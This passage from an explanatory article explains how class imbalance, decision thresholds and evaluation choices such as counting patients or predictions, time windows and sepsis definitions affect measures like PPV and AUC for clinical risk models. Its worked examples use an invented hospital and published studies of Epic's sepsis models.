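# Class imbalance and decision thresholds in clinical classifiers

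## How a risk score becomes an alert: terms and a worked example

A clinical risk model uses facts from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely the patient is to have a condition or develop it soon. Statisticians call the predicted outcome the *event*. It may be death in hospital, an unplanned move to intensive care, or sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Some models are regression equations with a few dozen terms, and others are machine-learning programs that combine many small decision trees. Epic Systems, an American seller of electronic health record software, released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to company figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis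 Prediction Model* by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026).

Most events that hospitals want to predict are uncommon. *Prevalence* is the share of cases in which the event occurs. In the 227,091 hospital encounters that Wong and colleagues studied, the prevalence of sepsis was 3.3%, or roughly thirty encounters without sepsis for each one with it. *Class imbalance* is a large difference between the number of cases without the event and the number with it. It strongly affects some performance measures and has no effect on others, so the same model can score very well on one and poorly on another.

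### From score to action

A risk model produces a number for each patient. Often the number is a probability, but some models produce only a score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of Epic's second sepsis model as a value from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes, that rises with the risk of sepsis but is not an absolute probability. A score of 25 therefore does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

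A number alone does not tell a nurse whether to do anything. The hospital therefore picks a *cut-off*, also called the decision threshold, and staff act when a patient's score is at or above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tie the cut-off to a specific decision, such as referring the patient, ordering another test or starting a treatment. (*The Lancet Digital Health* carried the final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).)

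*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) describes an alert system that Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues planned for an American teaching hospital. Another Epic model would score every inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above 65 would send clinicians a flag. Whoever received it would examine the patient and then gather the team to agree on a plan. Clinicians would not see the score itself. The designers thought the model ranked patients too poorly for differences between high scores to mean much, so every alert carried the same statement, that the patient had a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or an emergency team within the next 6 to 18 hours. The cut-off therefore discards information, because patients scoring 66 and 95 get the same flag and team meeting, while a patient scoring 64 gets no flag.

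### Seven hundred patients

An invented hospital has 700 patients, of whom 100 have the event and 600 do not. The ratio of non-events to events is 6:1, and the prevalence is one in seven (14.3%). Each patient receives a predicted risk, and the hospital sends an alert when that risk is one in seven or more. Placing the cut-off at the prevalence keeps the arithmetic simple but is not a recommendation.

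| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 (true positives) | 120 (false alarms) | 200 |
| No alert | 20 (missed events) | 480 (correct negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 600 | 700 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the cut-off flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged, here 480 of 600, also 80%. Both figures are calculated from the columns of the table, which group patients by outcome. A nurse answering an alert knows that the patient is in the flagged row and wants to know which column the patient belongs in, but the outcome is not yet known.

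The useful figure for her is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which machine-learning researchers call precision. It is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event, here 480 of 500, or 96%.

The PPV of 40% is an average over all 200 flagged patients, so it is higher than the risk at the cut-off. If the predicted risks are right, a patient exactly at the cut-off has a one-in-seven chance of the event, and many flagged patients have risks well above that.

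A PPV of 40% is fairly good for a warning system on a real ward. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a warning system on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Clinicians there wanted few false alerts and suggested two false alerts for each true one, and the developers looked for a cut-off that would give a PPV of 40%. In the first 19 months of use, the PPV was 27%. PPVs for sepsis alerts are often even lower. When Wong and colleagues set the cut-off at each of four health systems so that Epic's second model caught 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV ranged from 13% to 26%.

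The NPVs in that study were much higher, between 97% and 99%, mostly because the event was rare. An NPV needs to be compared with the proportion of all patients who don't have the event, which is what one would get without a model. In the invented hospital that proportion is 85.7%, so an NPV of 96% is a real gain. The gain was much smaller at the two Houston emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), where 96.3% of all encounters and 97.7% of encounters without an alert did not involve sepsis.

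### Why accuracy misleads

*Accuracy* is the share of all patients whom the cut-off classifies correctly. In the invented hospital, it is 80 true positives plus 480 true negatives out of 700 patients, or 80%. If the hospital switched the model off and never alerted anyone, it would be right about all 600 patients without the event and wrong about the other 100. Its accuracy would rise to 600 out of 700, or 85.7%, even though it would miss the 80 patients with the event whom the model finds.

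The reason is that accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed event as one error each. Compared with permanent silence, the model corrects 80 errors (the true positives) and introduces 120 new ones (the false alarms). It ends up 40 errors behind, which is 5.7% of 700. In general:

accuracy of the alert − accuracy of never alerting = (true positives − false alarms) / all patients

Sending alerts therefore gives higher accuracy than never alerting only when true positives outnumber false alarms, meaning that PPV is above 50%. At the 60% sensitivity setting, PPV was well below 50% at all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues.

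The Houston data show the same effect on a large scale. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 emergency encounters in 2023, when the first version of Epic's sepsis model sent a pop-up alert at a score of 6 or more. With sepsis at any point in the hospital encounter counted as a case, the alert produced 2,253 true positives, 4,930 false alarms, 3,180 missed cases and 135,522 correct negatives. It was therefore correct in 94.4% of encounters, while never alerting would have been correct in 96.3%.

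That comparison shows that accuracy is the wrong measure when the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Van Calster and colleagues consider equal harm very rare in medicine, where missing a sick patient is typically worse than checking a healthy one. The comparison does not show that a system should never alert, or settle whether the Houston alert was a bad one. The Houston study gave other reasons to think it was, including that half of the true positives came after sepsis had already begun.

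### The same model at a different prevalence

Now suppose the hospital has 600 patients with the event and the same 600 without it, a ratio of 1:1. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 80%, the alert finds 480 of the 600 events and still produces 120 false alarms. The PPV is now 480 out of 600 alerts, or 80%. It rose because there are more events to find and the same number of false alarms, not because the model improved.

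Bayes' rule gives the general relation, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a prevalence of one in seven means odds of 1 to 6. The rule then reads:

odds of the event after an alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, define the likelihood ratio of a positive result as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It compares how often the alert goes off for patients with the event and for patients without it. In the invented hospital this is 0.80/0.20, or 4. An alert multiplies the odds by four, whatever they were to begin with:

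- at a 6:1 ratio, 1/6 × 4 = 2/3, which is a probability of 40%;
- at a 1:1 ratio, 1 × 4 = 4, which is a probability of 80%.

If there is no alert, we multiply the odds by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity instead, which is 0.20/0.80, or one quarter. The odds fall from 1/6 to 1/24, so the chance of the event is 4%, which is 100% minus the 96% NPV.

When a disease is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test is very specific. Parikh and colleagues consider an eye scan for glaucoma in a population where 2.5% of people have the disease. The scan has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. A positive scan raises the probability of glaucoma to about 34%. Parikh and colleagues report 38% because they round the odds along the way. The rule also reproduces a published result for sepsis alerts. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues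 found a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 83% and a prevalence of 4.1%. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of about 3.5 gives a PPV of 13%, the figure they report.

This reasoning assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. The assumption is arithmetically sound because sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease and specificity only from patients without it. But Parikh and colleagues point out that tests detect severe disease more easily than early disease, so a hospital with sicker patients may find a different sensitivity as well as a different prevalence.

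### AUC, calibration and external validation

Unlike the measures so far, the *AUC* (also written AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher score than a random patient without it. It is 0.5 when the scores carry no information about the event and 1 when every patient with the event scores higher than every patient without it. Researchers disagree about how useful the AUC is when events are rare.

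*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% have the event. A high AUC does not guarantee good calibration, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but almost no patient would then reach the cut-off.

Miscalibration can greatly change how many patients a cut-off selects. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham had nearly equal AUCs (0.771 and 0.776), but Framingham overestimated risk. At the same 20% cut-off, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110.

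*External validation* means testing a finished model on patients from another place or time. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the testers apply the model as its developers specified it, without refitting it to the new data. Internal validation tests the model within the population that supplied the training data. Mansmann and Ön (2025) explain in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that it mainly checks for reproducibility and for overfitting, which occurs when a model learns chance patterns in its sample.

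Riley and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted to 2,188 patients from the western United States and tested on 38,642 others from the same trial. The AUC was 0.81. The total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but the model overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%, which the total did not show.

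### The assumption behind the arithmetic

The table of 700 patients describes one cut-off. Working out the results at another requires knowing how the scores are distributed. For the invented hospital, we make the simplest assumption, which is that scores follow one normal (bell-shaped) distribution among patients with the event and another, with the same spread, among patients without it. We also assume that the model is calibrated.

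The 80% figures then fix everything else. For a specificity of 80%, the cut-off must lie 0.84 standard deviations above the average score of patients without the event. For a sensitivity of 80%, it must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the average of patients with it. The two averages are therefore 1.683 standard deviations apart. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, show that for normal scores

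AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below *z*. With *d* = 1.683 the AUC is Φ(1.19), or about 0.88. Of the 60,000 possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without, the model ranks about 53,000 correctly. Prevalence does not appear in the formula.

The cut-off at a predicted risk of one in seven lies halfway between the two groups' average scores. The two curves have the same height there, so a score at that point is equally likely in either group. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the odds at 1 to 6 and the predicted risk at one in seven. The predicted risk is about 41% for a patient with the average score of the event group and about 4% for a patient with the average score of the other group.

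Real scores don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly, but its estimate of the AUC can still be close. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario hospitals, using a model that combined more than thirty measurements to predict death within 30 days. The observed AUC was 0.853, and the equal-spread formula gave 0.855. When age was the only predictor, the formula was less accurate, giving 0.790 when the observed AUC was 0.759, probably because age was further from a normal distribution than the combined score. The error also tended to grow in their simulations as the distributions became more lopsided.

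## Deciding what to count: patients or predictions, time window and outcome definition

The invented hospital scores each of its 700 patients once, so counting patients and counting predictions give the same table. Real warning systems rescore patients throughout their stay. Epic's second sepsis model scores a patient every 15 minutes, or 192 times in two days. Anyone evaluating such a model has to decide whether to count patients or scores, and the class ratio depends on that choice.

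Suppose the invented hospital starts scoring every patient once an hour for 48 hours, giving 33,600 predictions, and that all 100 events happen at the end of that time. An evaluator might count a prediction as having the event if the event follows within eight hours. That gives 800 predictions with the event and 32,800 without it, so the ratio goes from 6:1 to 41:1. If sensitivity and specificity both stayed at 80%, the PPV would fall from 40% to 9%, even though the patients and the model are the same. With a 24-hour window, the ratio would be 13:1 and the PPV 24%.

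### One score per stay or every score

Tuttle and colleagues made both counts on the same patients. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations, including emergency visits, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine in the Boston area between August and October 2024. The hospitals were running the general version of Epic's second model, which had not been retrained on Tufts patients, and staff did not see its scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 hospitalizations (3.3%), or about one for every 29 without sepsis. They used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

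The patient-level count used each hospitalization's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. The cut-off had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Alerts that preceded sepsis came a median of two hours before onset.

For the prediction-level count, Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission and repeated the check every hour. Each time, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated the results for each hour after admission and then averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more observations. The average AUC was 0.62 and the average PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

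We would expect the lower PPV from the arithmetic above. The class ratio does not affect AUC, so the lower AUC needs another explanation. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's performance because the evaluator uses knowledge of the outcome to choose which score to count. The method calculates sensitivity from an eight-hour window and specificity from an entire stay, so the resulting AUC does not describe any decision a clinician faces. It also leaves out false alerts that sepsis patients set off before the window. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off false alerts because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

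A longer stay gives a patient more chances to trigger a false alert. If a patient without sepsis had a 1% chance of a false alert each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of at least one would be 5% in five hours and 38% in 48 hours. Real scores are not independent from hour to hour, so the chance grows more slowly, but a patient's highest score never falls as the stay goes on.

Using each patient's highest score can also understate a model's performance if patients without the condition have longer records. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network trained on American intensive care data on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis there tended to have longer records, which gave them more chances of a high peak. When the researchers cut each of those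 records at the hour when a randomly paired patient developed sepsis, the AUC for peak scores rose by 0.08. A study that uses peak scores therefore needs to report how it handled differences in length of stay.

The size of the drop at Tufts is also unusual. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 per encounter and still 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction with a four-hour window. One possible reason is that those hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients and Tufts had not. The averaging may also contribute. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores reached the cut-off far more often in the first two hours than later. Pooling all hours raises the AUC when the model scores the dangerous early hours higher than the quiet later ones. Averaging hour by hour removes that gain and gives weight to late hours in which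 very few patients develop sepsis. The 0.62 is a fair measure of a hard task, separating patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time.

Tuttle and colleagues suggest reporting their prediction-level method alongside the patient-level method. The prediction-level results depend on the chosen window and time horizon and are harder to interpret clinically. The study covers a single regional health system, and its definition of sepsis may have missed some cases.

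Do and colleagues prefer to evaluate every prediction, because that is how a hospital uses the model. They note that a patient-level PPV describes whether flagged patients develop sepsis at some point, while a nurse needs to know whether this particular alarm means sepsis soon. The choice can change which of two systems looks better. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) silently ran a model that predicted emergencies such as resuscitation and unplanned intubation for 90 days in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They compared it with the staff's twice-daily meetings to identify children at high risk. The PPV was 12% for the model and 11% for the staff when counted by admission, but 4% and 10% when counted by alert. Counting by admission treats an admission with one true alert and several false ones as a success, whereas counting by alert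 includes every false alert. The staff were more precise per alert but caught only 23% of the emergencies, compared with 73% for the model.

### Muting repeated alerts

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off so that staff do not get the same warning repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the prediction-level AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and muting then hides the alerts closer to onset.

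I would be careful with this number, because it may partly reflect the scoring.

An alert seven hours before sepsis warns the staff, even if later alerts are muted. If the muted hours are counted as hours without an alert, an hourly count will show one success followed by several misses.

In Berlin, with the cut-off set to catch 80% of cases, muting further alarms for four hours after each one cut the rate from 0.74 to 0.18 alarms an hour for patients with sepsis and from 0.55 to 0.14 for those without. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so the remaining alarms were no better at distinguishing the two groups.

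### How far ahead the prediction looks

With a longer window, more predictions are followed by the event in time to count, which raises the PPV. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the PPV per prediction was 2% to 4% with a four-hour window and 13% to 26% when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. The AUC tends to fall with a longer window, because signs of illness are weaker further from onset. On Do and colleagues' held-out American test data, the AUC was 0.87 for sepsis within one hour and 0.84 for sepsis within six.

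Comparisons between studies can hide this pattern. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 systematic review, pooled 8 studies with lead times of up to four hours and 22 with longer ones. The average AUC was 0.89 for the shorter lead times and 0.93 for the longer ones. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily and the studies defined their windows differently, so the review does not show that predicting sepsis further ahead is easier.

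The time window should depend on what staff can do with the warning. Do and colleagues doubt that an alarm more than 12 hours before sepsis would prompt any specific action. Tweedy and colleagues counted an alert as true only if the emergency came between 1 and 24 hours later, because they judged that staff needed at least one hour to act.

### Which definition of sepsis

Hospital records contain no definitive entry for sepsis, so researchers infer it from varying combinations of culture orders, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Sepsis-3 is the usual definition in research, and the hospitals had trained their local version of Epic's second sepsis model on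 it. SEP-1 is used for American hospital quality reporting and relies on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is used for public health surveillance and requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Encounters without sepsis for each one with it | 33 | 83 | 50 |
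| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a cut-off balancing sensitivity and specificity | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUPRC, the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity, depends on prevalence. SEP-1 can therefore have the highest AUC but a lower AUPRC and PPV than Sepsis-3, which labels more than twice as many encounters as sepsis. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 for this model even though 94% of its alerts are false.

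The definitions also place sepsis onset at different times. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under ASE, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours under SEP-1. The AUC and the warning time rise in the same order. A later onset gives the model more data and more time to raise an alert, which probably explains some of the difference, though the definitions also identify different patients. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, 2021) note that a broader definition raises prevalence but may include milder cases, which are harder to distinguish from other intensive care patients.

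Researchers can apply the same outcome definition in different ways. Sepsis-3 does not specify when onset occurs, so researchers use the time of organ failure, the time when clinicians first suspected infection, or whichever came earlier. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three kinds of model on each of these onset times, using an American intensive care database. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the onset time and related settings. The worst model had an AUC of 0.844 when onset was the suspicion of infection, higher than the best model's 0.829 when onset was the earlier of the two times, so someone comparing those two numbers from separate papers would choose the wrong model.

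### Scores from after treatment began

Clinicians often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. In a survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A score that rises after the clinician orders antibiotics but before the onset time may count as an early prediction, even though it gives the clinician no new information.

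Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for Epic's first model, which used antibiotics as one of its inputs. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of those with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The results depended heavily on which scores the researchers allowed:

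| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Some of the last drop in AUC comes from having less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinician orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's. The Epic model therefore seems to have relied partly on clinicians' suspicions.

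The second model does much better on this test. Dutta and colleagues found that its performance fell little or not at all when they kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, which seems too broad given the lactate result.

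### Who is left out

In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and 0.3% of those involved sepsis. A model can easily rank most of these patients below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the prevalence was 10%, so the ratio of encounters without sepsis to those with it was 9:1, compared with 33:1 overall. The AUC in this group was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall, and the PPV at a balanced cut-off was 19.5%, compared with 11.4%. Including the visits that ended without admission therefore raised the AUC but lowered the PPV.

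Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, which removed different patients under each of their three definitions of onset. When they applied the strictest exclusion to all three, the AUC of their weakest model under the suspicion-of-infection definition fell from 0.844 to 0.795. Much of the apparent effect of the definition therefore came from the exclusions.

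Such exclusions can also hide missed cases. Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 hospitalizations in which the first score coincided with the onset of sepsis. This is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, since the model had no chance to predict sepsis before it began. But a hospital may want to know what share of all its sepsis cases the alert would catch in time. Counting the excluded hospitalizations as missed cases lowers the sensitivity from 62% to 56%.

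### What to put in writing first

Each of these choices can move an AUC or a PPV by more than the difference between two competing models. A hospital should therefore write them down before it calculates any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering version afterwards. The document needs to specify:

- whether a case is a stay, a prediction or an alert, and, if it is a stay, which score represents it and how the evaluators handle differences in length of stay;
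- the shortest and longest time between an alert and the event for the alert to count as true;
- the definition of the event, the exact moment of onset, and whether a second event in the same patient counts separately;
- which scores drop out, including those after onset and those after the first order for a test or treatment that signals suspicion;
- which patients drop out, with the number of events among them, and whether patients who fall ill before their first score count as missed;
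- how long an alert stays muted, and how the evaluators count the muted hours;
- the version of the model, and whether it has been trained on local patients.

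## What the AUC shows when events are uncommon

The AUC is the most commonly reported performance measure for clinical prediction models, and researchers have argued for twenty years about whether to trust it when events are rare. Many machine-learning researchers think it makes poor models look good, and they prefer measures based on PPV. Several groups of statisticians and biologists mostly agree with them on the arithmetic but reply that the AUC is sound and that people expect the wrong thing from it.

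### Why the class ratio drops out

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example small enough to check by hand. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these, 51 were abnormal and 58 were normal, giving 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal case. A pair scores one point if the abnormal case has the higher rating, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The total was 2,642 points, so the AUC was 2,642/2,958, or 0.893. The calculation does not assume any particular distribution of ratings.

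In the invented hospital, a typical patient with the event scores higher than about 530 of the 600 patients without it, or 88%. Suppose the hospital admits 500 more patients with the event, similar to the first 100. A typical new patient also outscores about 530 of the 600. The number of pairs rises from 60,000 to 360,000 and the number ranked correctly from about 53,000 to about 318,000, so the AUC is still 0.88. The hospital could also reach a 1:1 ratio by randomly dropping 500 of the patients without the event, which would leave 10,000 pairs, about 8,800 of them ranked correctly. In both cases, the AUC stays the same because the number of correctly ranked pairs changes by the same factor as the total.

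The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every cut-off. Neither rate depends on prevalence, so the curve stays the same at any ratio of events to non-events.

A change in how common the event is does not by itself change a classifier's expected AUC, though the AUC will vary from sample to sample. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated a poor, a middling and a good classifier on 10,000 cases, with the event present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. They repeated each combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three event rates.

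### What does change the AUC

The argument depends on the added or dropped patients being like the rest. In practice, when a hospital scores more people, the new patients usually differ from those it already scored. Suppose the invented hospital starts scoring 600 outpatients who come for routine checks. None of them has the event, and the model gives each of them a lower score than any patient who has it. They add 60,000 correctly ranked pairs, so the model now ranks about 113,000 of 120,000 pairs correctly and its AUC rises from 0.88 to 0.94.

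The AUC rose because the 600 added patients were easy to rank, not because the imbalance grew from 6:1 to 12:1. If they had resembled the patients already there, the AUC would have stayed at 0.88. The nurses notice no difference because they still get 200 alerts, of which 80 are true.

Richardson and colleagues got the same result with real data on antibodies. Adding randomly drawn negatives did not change the AUC, but adding only very low-scoring ones raised it. They think this explains the high AUCs that several earlier studies attributed to imbalance. The emergency visits at Mass General Brigham that ended without admission are another example of low-scoring negatives raising the AUC.

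The definition of the event can have a similar effect. Richardson and colleagues discuss a simulation in which the event was a value in the top few percent of a continuous scale. Making the event rarer also made it more extreme and easier to detect, so the AUC went up. The AUC may rise for the same reason at a hospital that counts only severe sepsis.

According to Tuttle and colleagues, published AUCs for Epic's first sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in the patients, the definition of sepsis and which scores are counted could produce that spread, as the results of Kamran and colleagues show, but a difference in prevalence alone could not.

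Chance matters too, especially when events are few. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much it would vary between samples of the same size:

SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }

Here *A* is the AUC, *n*₁ is the number of patients with the event, and *n*₀ is the number without it. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random patients with the event both outscore one random patient without it. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random patient with the event outscores two random patients without it. *Q*₁ is approximately *A*/(2 − *A*), and GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, approximates *Q*₂ as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

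For an AUC of 0.88, *A*² is 0.774, *Q*₁ is 0.786 and *Q*₂ is 0.824. With 100 events and 600 non-events, the sum in square brackets is 0.1 + 1.1 + 29.6, or 30.8. Dividing by 60,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.92. With 350 events and 350 non-events, the standard error would be 0.013 and the interval 0.85 to 0.91. Imbalance does not change the expected AUC, but it makes the estimate less certain for a given number of patients.

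When events are uncommon, the precision of the AUC depends mainly on the number of events, so collecting more patients without the event barely helps. With 100 events, increasing the non-events from 600 to 6,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.0227 to 0.0223. If only 20 of the 700 patients had the event, the standard error would be 0.05 and the confidence interval would run from 0.78 to 0.98, with values that would indicate anything from a mediocre model to an excellent one.

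These approximations assume exponentially distributed scores. For the invented hospital's normally distributed scores, the exact values of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ give standard errors of about 0.018 and 0.012, so the approximations somewhat overestimate the standard errors here.

### The case against the AUC

Richardson and colleagues trace the dispute to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who said that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. They reasoned that a large change in the number of false positives may change the false positive rate only slightly. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the argument and recommends the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, for unbalanced data.

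*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a search for a rare heart-rhythm disorder in a collection with 471 recordings without the disorder for each one with it. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 1% means almost five false alarms for every true case, so even a detector that found every case would have a PPV of only 18%. Yet on a ROC curve, a false positive rate of 1% is almost indistinguishable from zero. The researchers therefore chose between models by *average precision*, the usual way of calculating the AUPRC, and also reported the AUC.

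Saito and Rehmsmeier made a subtler objection in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They simulated classifiers that differ in where on the list they make their mistakes. Richardson and colleagues reused two of their score distributions, both with an AUC of exactly 0.80. Among the invented hospital's 700 patients, if the staff can tolerate only six false alarms, one classifier (A) finds 32 of the 100 events and the other (B) finds 4. If the staff insist on finding 95 events, A sets off 489 false alarms and B sets off 316. The AUC does not distinguish the two, although A is far better for a team that can see only a handful of patients and B is better for broad screening.

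This seems to me the critics' best point, and it does not depend on rarity.

A would beat B at the top of the list at a 1:1 ratio as well.

In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026), Ventura and colleagues argue in detail against relying on the AUC. They used records of 17,018 adults admitted with COVID-19 to 41 hospitals in Brazil between March 2020 and August 2022. They trained boosted decision trees to predict dialysis (needed by 9.5% of patients) and death in hospital (18%). They tested the models with tenfold cross-validation, each time training on nine tenths of the patients and testing on the remaining tenth.

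The AUC was 0.93 for dialysis and 0.945 for death. At a cut-off of 50%, however, the dialysis model identified only 37% of the patients who went on to need dialysis. Ventura and colleagues point out that a hospital without dialysis services could miss the chance to transfer the remaining patients early. They conclude that a high AUC can hide poor performance on the outcome that matters most, and they want researchers to report PPV, sensitivity and F1 (the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity) for each class.

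Their own results at lower cut-offs suggest a different reading:

| Cut-off for dialysis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 97% | 54% |
| 30% | 56% | 94% | 48% |
| 20% | 70% | 91% | 45% |
| 10% | 84% | 87% | 40% |

The AUC was 0.93 in every row. A 50% cut-off flags only patients whose predicted risk of needing dialysis is above 50%, and few patients reach that level when fewer than one in ten need it. At a 10% cut-off, the model flagged 84% of the patients who needed dialysis, with three false positives for every two true positives. The AUC correctly showed that the model could separate the two groups, but the 50% cut-off made poor use of that ability.

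Ventura and colleagues also describe the dialysis model's precision-recall curve as close to random because it approaches the diagonal, but a random score would produce a flat line at the prevalence, here 9.5%. The model's PPV was still 40% when it found 84% of cases.

Their experiments with resampling have a similar problem. One method, which removed patients who survived from the training data, cut the gap between sensitivity and specificity for death from 0.23 to 0.04, while the AUC only fell from 0.945 to 0.941. Ventura and colleagues take this as evidence that the AUC does not reflect an important improvement. But lowering the original model's cut-off to 20% gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%, an even smaller gap, without resampling. Another resampling method badly damaged the model, cutting its F1 for death from 0.72 to 0.35. They call the accompanying fall in AUC, from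 0.945 to 0.809, modest, but it means that the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 5.5% to 19%.

### The case for the AUC

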